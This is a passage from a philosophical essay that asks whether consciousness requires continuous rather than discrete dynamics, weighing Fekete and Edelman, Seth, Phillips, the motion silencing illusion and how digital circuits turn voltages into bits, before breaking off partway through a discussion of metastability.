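Ruffini, in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, an essay whose title quotes the view he rejects, argues that the whole opposition is a confusion. He defines computation as a relation between two dynamical systems. System A computes system B if a simplified description of A changes in exactly the same way as a simplified description of B:

C(A) ≅ C(B)

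C stands for coarse-graining, which groups many detailed states into one, and ≅ means that the two simplified systems have the same structure. A computer that simulates the ocean computes it in this sense, because the numbers in the computer change as the ocean's temperatures and currents do. The relation is symmetric, so the ocean also computes the computer. In Ruffini's view, everything that changes over time computes something, and denying that consciousness is computation means denying that it is a physical process.

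The definition is too easy to satisfy unless something limits the coarse-graining. If we group all of a system's states into one, the simplified system never changes and matches every other system simplified in the same way, so a brain and a teacup would compute each other. Ruffini could require descriptions that keep more detail, but he would have to say how much, and someone who thinks continuity is essential will say that a description in steps leaves out too much.

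Ruffini also appeals to the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer could simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. Van Gelder replied to arguments like this in 1998 that astronomers can compute the paths of the planets, but that doesn't make the solar system a digital computer. Ruffini could accept this, since he isn't using "computation" to mean what digital computers do, and van Gelder accepts that dynamical systems can compute in a broader sense. Their views are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, but agreeing on what "computation" means wouldn't tell us whether a digital machine could have a mind.

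Ruffini offers a more specific account of agents that might have experience. They have a compact model of the world, value some states over others, and choose actions by simulating the alternatives. None of this obviously requires continuous change. Ruffini thinks the continuity of the physical world is probably only a feature of our models, but that claim about physics is speculative, and his account of agents doesn't seem to depend on it.

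Nearly thirty years after the dynamical hypothesis, specialists still disagree about the term "computation," which van Gelder and his critics argued over. The Transmitter's podcast *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (December 2026) brought together the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela. Despite the title, the host, Paul Middlebrooks, left the question open, asking them whether and how brains compute, and whether scientists should use the term "computation" for brain activity at all.

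### From cognition to experience

Even if van Gelder is right about cognition, it does not follow that experience needs continuous dynamics. Watt's governor changes continuously and is tightly coupled to the engine, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Coupled, continuous change is therefore not enough for experience, and showing that it is necessary requires further premises.

One claim is that experience depends on how a system changes and not only on what it can do, since a digital governor can also keep an engine steady. Another is that continuity in particular matters. The systems van Gelder admires also have definite rates of change, mutual influence between their parts, and stable patterns, and a machine that moves in steps can have all of these. Fekete and Edelman, who tie experience to the paths a system's activity takes through its possible states, try to give a reason to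 think continuity matters to experience even if it doesn't matter to cognition.

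## Why might experience in particular need continuous dynamics?

A thermometer shows 20 degrees only because people agreed on a scale, but a headache hurts whether or not anyone interprets the brain of the person who has it. Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman build their case for continuity on this difference. Fekete and Edelman (2011), in *Towards a computational theory of experience*, work out what a computational theory would need in order to explain experience. In a 2012 chapter, *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, Fekete and Edelman turn to a digital computer that simulates neurons. Together the two works give roughly this argument:

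1. Whether a system has an experience, and what the experience is like, depends on the system itself and not on anyone's interpretation of it.
2. A computational theory of experience therefore has to rely on structure that the system's own activity creates, at a level of description that the system itself determines.
3. That structure belongs to the space of paths the activity can take over time, not to the pattern of activity at a single moment.
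4. A digital computer that simulates neurons matches the structure only in part, and it can't have some essential properties of real neurons or some fundamental properties of experience.
5. Only time-continuous, open, analog dynamical systems can have what the computer lacks. (An open system is one that its surroundings act on while it runs.)

So if a machine can be conscious at all, it has to be a system of that kind and not a digital computer.

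Many functionalists would accept the first step. The second is more demanding, as an example from Balduzzi and Tononi shows. A camera chip with a million photodiodes, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states to someone viewing the whole picture. But the photodiodes don't affect one another, so without a viewer the chip is just a million separate two-state devices. Edelman and Fekete cite this example alongside their own principle that activity "must impose structure on experience intrinsically, or not at all."

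### Paths instead of snapshots

Many theories treat a mental state as a list of how active each neuron is at one moment. For example, if three cells respond to red, green and blue light and only the red cell is active, the list is (1, 0, 0). The zeros matter, because (1, 1, 1) would mean white. Fekete and Edelman object that inactive cells would then be shaping the person's current experience. They also object that the space of all such lists is uniform, with nothing in the space itself to group some lists together or separate them from others.

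They propose that an experience is a path through the space of possible activity, and that its richness depends on the trajectory space, the space of paths the system can take. Suppose, for example, that a single pulse of activity travels around a ring of neurons once a second, clockwise or anticlockwise, and never jumps or turns back. Its path over one second then depends only on where it starts and which way it goes.

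We can define the distance between two paths as the widest gap between their pulses during the second. Two pulses that go the same way and start 10 degrees apart stay 10 degrees apart, so their paths are close together. Two pulses that go opposite ways are on opposite sides of the ring at some moment, so their paths are 180 degrees apart. If we gradually shift the starting point of a clockwise path all the way around the ring, we pass through neighbouring paths and return to the first one, so the clockwise paths form a closed loop. The anticlockwise paths form another, and no series of small shifts leads from one loop to the other, so the trajectory space is two separate loops. Unlike a path, a snapshot shows where the pulse is but not which way it is going.

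If activity can appear anywhere on the ring at any moment, every path is possible, and nothing separates one group of paths from another. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019) argue in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, a successor to the 2011 theory, that such a system draws no distinctions of its own and has no experience. They also expect little experience at the other extreme, when all the neurons fire in step for a long time and the system can do few different things.

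Paths take time, so someone might worry that the brain would have to finish a path before there was a fact about which experience it was having. Edelman (2012), in *Being in Time*, replies that the brain is always active, so a stimulus redirects a path that is already under way and that the brain's history has shaped.

The objection about silent cells is harder to answer. The richness of an experience is supposed to depend on the whole space of paths the brain could take. But if a cell that isn't firing can't contribute to an experience, it's unclear how a path the brain isn't taking could. Fekete and Edelman could reply that the connections that make those paths possible exist now, but so do the connections that would have let the silent cell fire. Moyal and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring the amount of experience from the path the system actually takes. They still use the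 space of possible paths to measure how much the system could represent.

None of this yet favours continuity. A path can consist of steps.

### A computer that simulates neurons

Suppose a computer simulates a thousand neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, advancing simulated time by a tenth of a millisecond at each step. For each neuron, it reads the stored voltage and the incoming current from memory, calculates the change, and writes the new voltage back. The voltages at the end of each step trace a path close to the one the equation describes.

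The machine's activity follows a different path. If one processor updates the neurons one at a time, it passes through 999 partly updated states between each complete state and the next, and these correspond to nothing in the network. The machine stores −70 as a row of bits, which need not be physically more similar to the row for −69 than to the row for a letter of the alphabet. The processor may also run unrelated programs between updates. To recover the network's path, someone has to know which memory locations to read, when to read them and how to decode them.

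This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on computational organisation and that running the right program is enough. They have to explain why the level at which the machine is a network of neurons is the one that matters, and they can't appeal to what the programmer intended.

But the problem comes mostly from how a general-purpose computer shares its hardware among tasks, and an engineer could remove much of it while keeping the discrete time steps. A digital chip could have a separate circuit for each neuron, with wires for synapses, and update all the circuits on the same clock tick. There would be no partly updated memory and no need to look up which memory location stands for which neuron. So even if Fekete and Edelman are right about the ordinary computer, they need a further reason to exclude every discrete machine.

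### Does intrinsic structure have to be continuous?

One possible reason is that digital states mean something only by convention, so the function a circuit computes depends on how we label its voltages. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND. If low stands for 1 and high for 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

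The gate's behaviour doesn't depend on the labels, though. Under either convention, one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three. Likewise, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote their equations with voltages of the opposite sign to today's convention, and no neuron behaved differently when the convention changed. In both cases, people choose the names, but the system itself fixes the pattern of causes and effects. If intrinsic structure is the structure that stays the same under relabelling, discrete systems have it too.

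Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi founded, is an example of a theory that requires intrinsic content but not continuity. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, hold that what an experience means to its subject is the same thing as how it feels, and that both come from the causes and effects that a set of units has on itself. As Moyal and colleagues point out, Tononi's group originally formulated the theory for discrete systems whose units are either on or off. Whether or not the theory is true, it shows that someone can take the first two steps of Fekete and Edelman's argument without reaching their conclusion. (Its supporters also expect ordinary computers to have little or no consciousness, but because of how the hardware is connected.)

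Fekete and Edelman could reply that experience needs the particular structure of a trajectory space, and that only a continuous system has such a space. We can test this by replacing the ring with twelve digital circuits in a circle. At each tick, twelve times a second, the active circuit activates the neighbour on the side set by a stored bit. There are only 24 paths, one for each starting point and direction. Two paths in the same direction from neighbouring circuits are 30 degrees apart, and two in opposite directions are at least 150 degrees apart. If we link every two paths that are no more than 100 degrees apart, we get two separate loops, as in the continuous ring.

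The resemblance ends below 30 degrees, when the discrete loops break up into isolated points. That may not matter, because Moyal and colleagues recommend persistent homology, a method for finding shapes that stay the same over a range of scales. The two loops appear at every scale from 30 degrees to just under 120, and with more circuits and faster ticks they would appear at finer scales too.

A defender of continuity can object that a finite set of states has no built-in nearness, so an observer might have supplied the angles. In the continuous ring, a slight push moves the pulse to a nearby path, so the physics determines which paths are neighbours. But the digital ring also has distances that don't depend on an observer, since activity needs one tick to reach the next circuit and six to reach the opposite side. In the general-purpose computer, however, the causal distances between memory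 locations have little to do with the distances between simulated neurons.

So a discrete system can have a trajectory space with the same structure at its own resolution, at least in simple cases. It is harder to tell whether a brain's trajectory space has important structure that no discrete system could match, especially since the brain may be chaotic. A defender of continuity would have to identify such structure and show that experience depends on it.

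### A later version of the theory

Moyal and colleagues keep only part of the 2012 conclusion. They still exclude "digital computation in its familiar form" because, they argue, its states represent things by convention. But they don't repeat the claim that only analog systems qualify. They say that computation can take place in discrete or continuous systems, and that an artificial group of neurons could have the same experience as a biological one if the two changed state in the same pattern. Continuity remains mainly in their definition of a system as something whose states change over continuous time according to differential equations.

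Experience itself is close to discrete in this theory. Moyal and colleagues identify its contents with macrostates, each of which groups many detailed brain states. They think this grouping is necessary because people can't notice arbitrarily small differences in colour or loudness. An experience is then a route through a graph, with macrostates as points and transitions as arrows. If someone looks at a red dot for 600 milliseconds instead of 500, the only change to the graph is a number attached to one point.

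The boundaries between macrostates have to persist as the system changes, so that the system's own behaviour separates them, rather than an observer's choice. A digital memory cell seems to meet this condition. The circuit pushes a voltage below a threshold down to the low level and a voltage above it up to the high level, so its own behaviour separates the two states. Only what the states stand for is conventional. Moyal and colleagues define experience by the macrostates and their transitions, not by what anyone takes them to stand for, so it's hard to see why this convention should count against the computer.

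They could answer that the cell's two states are too simple, and that the machine as a whole lacks the right pattern of macrostates. The brain, they think, moves between patterns of activity that hold together for a while and then break up by themselves, and few programs make a processor do anything similar. That would be an objection to the machine's organisation, which a different design might fix.

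The methods they recommend also fit poorly with the claim that the structure of experience is essentially continuous. They want to estimate that structure from recordings such as EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp, and they appeal to a theorem by Floris Takens that a series of samples of one variable can reveal the shape of a whole system's dynamics. This suggests that a discrete description can capture the structure they care about. It doesn't show that a discrete system could be conscious, because a list of samples doesn't have the dynamics it describes.

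### What brains do and what they are

The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he lists continuous electromagnetic fields and the fine timing of neural events among the things that might matter to consciousness and that ordinary computation leaves out. He adds that a digital computer can approximate continuous processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly.

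He argues more broadly that with brains it is "hard and perhaps impossible to separate what they do from what they are." One of his examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. An artificial neuron that replaced a real one would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Another is a 2023 finding by Chintaluri and Vogels that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A spike may therefore be part of the cell's upkeep as well as a signal, so an engineer can't copy the signalling without the chemistry.

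Milinkovic and Aru make a similar argument about the brain's scales, but Seth gives more weight to life. A living cell constantly rebuilds the material it is made of, while a computer doesn't. Seth (2026) connects this with time in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. In passages that Gardels quotes in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Seth writes that living things must continually resist decay, which anchors their activity in continuous time, and that experience itself "flows".

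A process can be continuous in the sense that it can't stop for long, or in the mathematical sense. A cell's upkeep is continuous in the first sense but needn't be in the second, and much of metabolism consists of separate reactions between individual molecules. Seth's argument from life supports continuity in the first sense, while the case against machines that move in steps depends on the second. An electronic analog computer has continuous voltages but isn't alive, so a biological naturalist has no more reason to call it conscious than a digital one.

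Seth claims only to have made computational functionalism less plausible, not to have disproved it. He also describes how to check part of his case, using measures of whether a high-level description of a system is closed, meaning that finer details wouldn't improve predictions of what happens at the high level. Conventional computers are designed to be closed in this sense. If a description of the brain in terms of spikes also turned out to be closed, the continuous voltages beneath the spikes wouldn't improve its predictions. Seth doubts that brains work this way, because there was no evolutionary pressure to keep their levels separate.

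Moyal and Edelman (2019) also want a theory that starts from the physical system, but they disagree with Seth about levels. They point out that an organism's molecules change all the time, yet it remains the same organism because the pattern of their interactions persists. If experience is a kind of computation, they think, the same separation of levels has to apply to it. This fact by itself doesn't show who is right, because Seth could reply that the replacement of molecules is the kind of self-maintenance he thinks matters.

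### Rhythms in the tissue

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that people who compare brains to artificial networks leave out half of what a nervous system does. In *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (Nautilus, September 2026), he describes two sides to brain activity. One is signalling from cell to cell, which he agrees is easy enough to program. The other is diffuse electrical activity across many cells, with the large-scale rhythms that show up on an EEG. The interviewer takes his view to be that a conscious system must generate such rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith's own wording is more careful. He suspects that the rhythms aren't just a by-product, because they are linked to attention in both fruit flies and people.

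Godfrey-Smith (2026) takes seriously the view that brain rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, which may change when the machine works harder but plays no part in the computing. A second possibility is that rhythms help keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to what anyone thinks or feels. Correlations like those in Miller's anaesthesia studies can't rule out either view. He concedes that showing the rhythms do more isn't easy. An experiment would have to alter a rhythm without changing the signals between cells, and then find a change in experience.

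If he is right, a standard computer simulation of a brain would lack something. It would store numbers for the strength of the rhythm at each place, but no large-scale field would spread through the machine and act on its parts. Ruffini counts the oscillations as computation, but that doesn't settle whether the stored numbers can do what the field does.

Godfrey-Smith's requirement is about what is physically present, and a physical rhythm doesn't need a continuous source. A loudspeaker makes real sound waves from a digital recording. An engineer could use digital circuits to drive electric fields and let the fields influence the circuits in return. The machine would then have a physical rhythm, even though its circuits worked in steps. Godfrey-Smith might still say that the fields had the wrong origin or the wrong form. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*,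 he places the important oscillations at the membranes of living cells, and the article's introduction adds that he thinks artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. That would be a reason to doubt that the machine was conscious, but it wouldn't depend on the circuits working in steps.

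## Does experienced continuity require a continuous physical process?

When a ball rolls across a table, we see it glide. It doesn't seem to vanish from one place and turn up in the next. Seth's remark that experience "flows" suggests an argument for continuity that starts from how experience seems:

1. We experience some changes as smooth.
2. If we experience a change as smooth, our experience itself changes smoothly.
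3. If our experience changes smoothly, so does the physical process that produces it.
4. So a machine that moves in steps can't experience smooth change as we do.

The argument relies on the mirroring principle, which holds that the temporal structure of what we experience must match that of the experience itself or of its vehicle (the physical process that carries it). The principle combines experience mirroring (line 2), which connects the ball's apparent motion with the experience of it, and brain mirroring (line 3), which connects that experience with events in the brain.

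The argument needs both experience mirroring and brain mirroring. Without experience mirroring, an unchanging experience could present a smooth motion, as a single sentence can describe a long journey. Without brain mirroring, a smoothly changing experience could depend on a process that moves in steps. Even with both, the conclusion is fairly weak, because a machine that couldn't experience smooth change might still have jerky or unchanging experiences.

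### Why experience might match what it presents

In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) defends experience mirroring, which he calls the naïve view. He notes that an experience of a green square isn't green or square, but an experience of a tune does take time, and some parts of it come before others. So we can ask how the order and duration of our experiences relate to those of the things we experience, and Phillips thinks the natural answer is that they match. On his view, when we misperceive the order of two events, our experience matches the order they seem to have.

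Phillips supports this with simple questions. When a traffic light changes from amber to red, which came first, your experience of amber or your experience of red? When someone knocks twice, did your experience of the first knock last longer than your experience of the second? People can answer these easily, but we reject the question of which of two experiences of coloured patches was itself redder. He concludes that we know about the timing of our own experiences, and that anyone who denies the match has to say that our experience misleads us about itself.

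Having one experience after another isn't enough to experience them as a succession. If you see one flash now and another in two hours, you don't see one flash follow the other. William James made this point in 1890, and it has become a slogan, but Hoerl's *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling of Succession* finds three quite different arguments behind it. Phillips argues that the basic units of experience are stretches of perhaps half a second, not moments, and that what is true of someone's experience at an instant depends on the stretch around it. A batsman who watches a ball for half a second sees it move at every instant in that time, but only because each instant belongs to the longer experience.

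Phillips's view doesn't by itself imply that experience is continuous, however. He says that experience matches only the temporal properties it presents, and that it doesn't take on structure too fine for us to discriminate. He discusses succession, order, relative duration and simultaneity, and a process that moves in steps can have all of these. If state A lasts for steps 1 to 4, state B for steps 5 and 6, and state C for steps 5 to 8, then A comes before B, A lasts twice as long as B, and B and C begin together. The naïve view leads to continuous experience only if we experience change as strictly continuous, which is a stronger claim than that we notice no steps.

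### Time represented and time of representing

Daniel Dennett, partly in work with Marcel Kinsbourne, argued in the early 1990s that people confuse the time an experience represents with the time at which the brain represents it. As Phillips explains the view, someone who experiences a flash and then a bang needs a representation with the content "flash, then bang", but the brain could produce the part about the bang first. Similarly, a novelist can describe a murder in chapter one and the quarrel that led to it in chapter ten, and readers still know that the quarrel came first.

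Phillips replies that novels, letters and pictures are poor comparisons, because they don't unfold in time as experience does. Film does, and within a scene the order of the images usually matches the order of the events. This supports experience mirroring, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to prove continuity, because a film matches the order and duration of what it shows while using still frames to show smooth motion.

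Dennett's main evidence comes from illusions in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. In the cutaneous rabbit, a device taps someone's arm fifteen times in quick succession, with five taps at the wrist, five 10 centimetres nearer the elbow, and five another 10 centimetres beyond that. People feel the taps hop up the arm with roughly even spacing, so the second tap seems to land a little above the wrist. If the device stops after five taps, people feel all five at the wrist. With 60 milliseconds between taps, the first tap away from the wrist comes 240 milliseconds after the second tap, yet it affects where people feel the second tap.

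Perhaps people briefly feel the second tap at the wrist, and a false memory then replaces the true one. That explanation conflicts with the naïve view, because the illusory sequence would then be the content of a later experience that doesn't itself unfold as the taps seem to. Or perhaps experience lags far enough behind the taps for the brain to take the later ones into account. The naïve view allows a delay, but Dennett thinks people can respond consciously to events too quickly for the delay to be that long. Phillips thinks both explanations wrongly assume that we can say what someone feels at an instant without considering what they feel just afterwards. If half-second stretches of experience are basic, the second tap belongs to a different stretch when more taps follow, so it can feel different.

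In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, Lee (2014) grants that mirroring is plausible when we introspect but argues that it is wrong. Lee holds that an experience of three notes may take some time to occur, but that it is a single experience of the whole sequence rather than an experience of the first note, then one of the second, then one of the third.

A simple motion detector suggests how this could work. It compares the signal from one spot on the retina with a delayed signal from a neighbouring spot and responds when the two arrive together. The response indicates that something moved, though nothing in the response moves. A brain full of such detectors could represent smooth motion without going through a matching series of states. But the detector doesn't feel anything, so it can't show that experience works the same way.

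### Dots that seem to stop changing

Suchow and Alvarez (2011), in *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change*, describe an illusion that may be a direct counterexample to experience mirroring. They showed people a ring of 100 dots that were all changing in colour, brightness, size or shape. Viewers looked at the centre of the ring while attending to all the dots. In the colour version, each dot moves smoothly around the colour wheel. While the ring is still, the changes are obvious. When it rotates, the dots seem to change more slowly, and at high speeds they almost seem to stop changing, though their colours are changing as fast as before.

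To measure the effect, Suchow and Alvarez asked viewers to adjust the speed of colour change in the still ring until it looked like the change in the rotating one. Watzl (2012) reports in *Silencing the experience of change* that viewers chose speeds two to ten times slower than the real speed in the rotating ring, and that they chose slower speeds when the ring turned faster.

Suchow and Alvarez tested whether the visual system stops updating the colours when the ring moves. They let the ring rotate for about two seconds and then suddenly changed the colour of a dot. If a viewer still saw a dot as red after it had turned blue, a jump back to red should have gone unnoticed. Viewers almost always noticed such jumps. They tended to miss jumps to colours near the dot's current colour, but they noticed even a jump of 20 degrees around the colour wheel more than half the time. So viewers seem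 to keep track of the colours the dots actually have.

Watzl concludes that a viewer's experience goes through the same colours at the same rate whether or not the ring is rotating, but presents a fast change when the ring is still and a slow one when it rotates. If so, the temporal structure of experience doesn't match the temporal structure of what it presents. The results with the sudden jumps don't fit the alternative, that the experience itself slows down, because an experience that ran five times too slowly would be eight seconds behind the dots after ten seconds of rotation.

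Watzl also considers whether the visual system might update the colours less often when the ring rotates, say ten times a second instead of a hundred. If a dot's colour moves 100 degrees around the colour wheel each second, a hundred updates would change the experienced colour in steps of 1 degree and ten updates in steps of 10 degrees, but both would cover 100 degrees in a second. With fewer updates, the change should therefore look jerkier but no slower, yet viewers say it looks slower. The effect also does not depend on viewers losing track of moving dots, since Suchow and Alvarez demonstrated it with motion behind the dots instead in *Background motion silences awareness of foreground change*.

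Phillips interprets the illusion differently. Turi and Burr (2013), in *The "motion silencing" illusion results from global motion and crowding*, placed a ring of target dots between two rings of similar dots that moved in the same way. Viewers saw two displays and had to say which one had targets that changed size. They attribute the illusion to the motion of the whole pattern combined with crowding, which is the difficulty of picking out an object at the edge of vision when others are close to it. Phillips, in *Breaking the silence*, argues that if crowding is the explanation, the illusion is no more of a problem for the naïve view than ordinary change blindness, in which people miss a large difference between two pictures, for instance because a flash separates them. Failing to notice a fast change isn't the same as experiencing a slow one. *Attention moderates the motion silencing effect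 for dynamic orientation changes*, a study from December 2024, also describes the illusion as a failure to detect an obvious change.

This reply works best for fast rotation, when viewers notice almost no change. It is less convincing at moderate speeds, when viewers can choose a definite slower speed that looks the same. But they are judging a crowded ring that they aren't looking at directly, and someone who misses some of the changes might well choose a slower match. The illusion is evidence against experience mirroring but doesn't clearly refute it.

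It is also evidence about speed rather than smoothness, since the colours seem to change smoothly whether or not the ring is moving. But if Watzl is right that a change can seem slow while the experience of it changes fast, then someone who thinks a change can seem smooth only if the experience of it changes smoothly needs to explain why smoothness is different from speed in this respect.

### From experience to the brain

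Watzl points out that defenders of experience mirroring can reject brain mirroring. They can say that our experiences come in the order in which events seem to happen, even if the brain processes behind them don't. But there is a fairly strong argument for one form of brain mirroring. Most people who think consciousness depends on the brain accept supervenience, the principle that there is no difference in experience without a physical difference. Suppose your experience goes through infinitely many different states while you watch a light grow brighter for a second. If your experience at each moment depends on the physical state at that moment, the physical process has to go through infinitely many states too. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through only about three billion bit states in that second, so it couldn't produce that experience unless the experience depended on the continuous voltages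 beneath the bits.

On Phillips's view, continuous experience may not require a continuous physical process. If half-second stretches of experience are basic, experience at a moment doesn't have to depend on the physical state at that moment. A whole stretch of physical activity could determine a whole stretch of experience, and finitely many things can determine something continuous. For example, three points determine a parabola of the form y = ax² + bx + c, though the curve passes through infinitely many points. It isn't clear how finitely many steps in a brain or a machine could determine a smooth experience, but supervenience doesn't rule it out.

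*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) uses supervenience to argue against a theory that conscious perception itself comes in steps. Michael Herzog and colleagues, who proposed the theory, think that the brain unconsciously analyses what we see for up to 400 milliseconds and then makes the result conscious all at once. On their view, the result includes duration as a kind of label, so an experience of a long event needn't itself be long. Fekete also co-wrote, with Edelman, the argument that only continuous machines could be conscious.

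Herzog and colleagues rely on the colour-phi illusion. A green disc appears briefly in one place, then a red disc in another. People see a single disc that moves and changes colour about halfway. They can't experience the change to red before the red disc has appeared, so the brain must put the sequence together afterwards. Fekete and colleagues agree, but think the brain could do it with a sliding window, a period of recent input that it keeps updating.

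Their conceptual objection is a dilemma. If one unchanging brain state produces the experience of the whole sequence, then either we don't experience the disc in different places at different times, or our experience changes while the brain state behind it doesn't, which would violate supervenience.

Lee or Dennett could accept the dilemma's description of the brain state and still deny that it violates supervenience. An experience can present the disc in different places at different times without itself changing, if the times it represents differ from the time when it occurs. Supervenience requires a change in the brain state only when the experience changes, so the objection assumes something like experience mirroring. *Building perception block by block*, a reply from Herzog's side, argues that the objection works only against qualia realists (roughly, people who think experiences have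 felt qualities beyond the information the brain encodes), and that simple sliding windows can't explain apparent motion.

Fekete and colleagues also argue that neurons are too slow for perception to come in steps. If the disc in colour phi passes through ten positions in a cycle of about 350 milliseconds, the brain has to switch states about 29 times a second. They used recordings from the visual cortex of an awake monkey to predict the cortex's response to a signal that switched abruptly. The predicted response had clear steps at two switches a second, but at twenty the steps blurred into a smooth wave. They argue that a switch is discrete only if it is nearly instantaneous, because otherwise an observer has to decide where one state ends and the next begins.

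These results suggest that the brain activity behind our perception of motion changes smoothly at these speeds, but the limit applies to neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, so the slowness of neurons is no reason to think a machine couldn't update its states fast enough.

Fekete and colleagues require only that if one experience comes before another, the brain events behind them occur in the same order. They don't require the brain to use time to represent time. A machine that runs in discrete steps can meet their condition. They also ask whether a stream of experience made of many overlapping discrete events would differ in any meaningful way from a continuous one. If it wouldn't, it is hard to see why Fekete and Edelman were right to insist on a machine that is continuous in time.

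### Is experience continuous at all?

The first line of the argument seems the hardest to doubt, but it is ambiguous. Suppose a film shows a ball crossing a 12-metre-wide screen in ten seconds. At the usual 24 frames a second, the ball appears in 240 places, 5 centimetres apart. Viewers see it glide and don't notice the gaps, but they haven't checked each gap and found the ball there.

The film's gaps are outside the viewer, and the brain might fill them in to produce a continuous experience. But experience itself could also have gaps that nobody notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* describes a "cinematic model", in which the stream of consciousness is a succession of static states, like the frames of a film. In *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change*, Phillips compares a similar picture to a zoëtrope, a spinning drum in which a strip of still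 figures looks like a single moving one. He rejects this picture because he thinks experiences of change don't consist of static parts. Someone who accepts his objection could still hold that the underlying physical process moves in steps.

We can't tell by introspection whether experience is strictly continuous. Suppose a light grows steadily brighter for one second, your experience of its brightness goes from level 100 to level 200, and you can't notice a difference in your experience of less than two levels. If your experience changes continuously, you will say the change was smooth. You will say the same if it goes through 1,000 steps of a tenth of a level, because each step is a twentieth of the smallest difference you can notice. With training, you might learn to notice differences a hundred times smaller, but then 100,000 steps would seem just as smooth. However sharp your introspection,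 some finite sequence of steps is too fine for you to tell from a continuum.

When people say that their experience is smooth, this is good evidence that it has no gaps large enough for them to notice, but it doesn't show whether experience is a continuum or a very fine sequence. Even gaps much larger than the steps of such a sequence can go unnoticed. Each eye has a blind spot, a part of its view several times wider than the full moon for which it has no light receptors, but people who close one eye don't see a hole there.

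Wilfrid Sellars took the smoothness of appearances much more seriously in an argument about colour from the early 1960s. His example was a pink ice cube, which looks pink all the way through, with no part too small to be pink. Physicists describe the cube as a collection of colourless particles, and Sellars thought that no arrangement of them could add up to an unbroken pink. Locating the pink in the mind doesn't help if the mind is a brain, because the brain is also a collection of particles. His reasoning became known as the grain argument, because experience seems to have a finer grain than the matter that is supposed to produce it. Sellars concluded that a complete science would have to add new basic entities to its account of beings that can feel.

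The argument from experienced continuity closely resembles the argument about colour, with smooth change in place of unbroken colour and steps in place of particles. In *Time and the Domain of Consciousness*, Hoerl considers time an especially stark case of the general problem that interested Sellars, that of how to reconcile the world as it seems to us with the world as science describes it. But the argument about colour, if it worked, would count against the brain as much as against a computer, since both consist of particles. The argument about time might not count against the brain, because physicists usually describe particles as moving continuously.

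The usual reply to Sellars is that the cube only looks pink all the way through. Our visual system detects no gaps in the pink, but it doesn't follow that anything in the cube or the brain is pink without gaps. Someone sympathetic to Sellars could answer that this distinction between how things look and how they are applies to ice cubes but not to experiences, so if an experience seems smooth to the person who has it, then it is smooth.

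That answer is reasonable if "smooth" means that the person finds no breaks, however carefully they attend. But experience could be smooth in that sense and still change in 100,000 tiny steps a second. If "smooth" means that experience passes through every intermediate state, as a curve passes through every point between its ends, then an experience that seems smooth may not be. Someone who thinks our experience is continuous in this stricter sense needs a theory of experience that says so, because we can't find out by paying attention.

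## Is a digital computer itself a continuous physical system?

A processor changes in discrete steps when described in bits, but continuously when described in volts. So anyone who thinks digital computers can't be conscious because consciousness requires continuous dynamics has to explain why the continuous changes in voltage don't count. The answer depends on how engineers get bits from voltages.

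### How voltages become bits

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* starts with an analog circuit that represents a black-and-white picture as a changing voltage, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and the values between for greys. The voltage passes through a chain of blocks that either copy it or turn V into 1 − V. With an even number of inversions, the output should match the original picture, but it is blurred. Every block adds a small error, and later blocks can't correct it because a slightly wrong voltage is also the right voltage for a slightly different grey. If each of twenty copying blocks raised the voltage by a hundredth of a volt, black would end up a fifth of the way to white.

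Digital circuits avoid this by giving up the greys. Engineers choose a low range of voltages for 0 and a high range for 1, and leave a forbidden range between them in which they promise nothing about how the circuit behaves. They also set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. One of MIT's examples is an inverter, a gate whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. It works with these limits:

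- An output of 0.5 volts or less sends a 0.
- An input of 1 volt or less counts as a 0.
- An input of 3 volts or more counts as a 1.
- An output of 3.5 volts or more sends a 1.

Suppose a gate sends a 0 at 0.4 volts, and interference on the wire raises the voltage to 0.9. The next inverter still receives a valid 0 and outputs at least 3.5 volts, a proper 1, so the interference has no effect on any later bit.

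Restoring the levels requires gain, meaning that over part of the range a small change in the input produces a larger change in the output. As the inverter's input rises by two volts, from 1 to 3, its output has to fall by at least three volts, from 3.5 to 0.5. Elsewhere the output hardly responds to the input, so the noise disappears there.

A voltage still takes time to move from one range to the other, and it crosses the forbidden range on the way. These crossings don't affect the stored bits, because a storage element called a flip-flop copies its input only at each clock tick, after the signals have settled, and holds that value until the next tick. The input must stay steady for a short time before and after the tick, a rule called the dynamic discipline in slides from the University of Washington (2007). If every signal obeys this rule, the bits at successive ticks form a discrete-time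 system.

### When a bit hovers

Designers can't impose the rule on signals from outside, such as a key press or a message from a chip with its own clock. These signals can change just as the clock ticks, and the flip-flop may then catch a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. Engineers call this metastability. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball stopped on top of a hump, where the slightest breeze will send it down one side or the other.

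The part of the flip-flop that stores the bit is a loop of two inverters, each feeding the other. Let V be the difference between their two voltages. Near the halfway point, V obeys a differential equation:

τ dV/dt = V, so V(t) = V₀ exp(t/τ)

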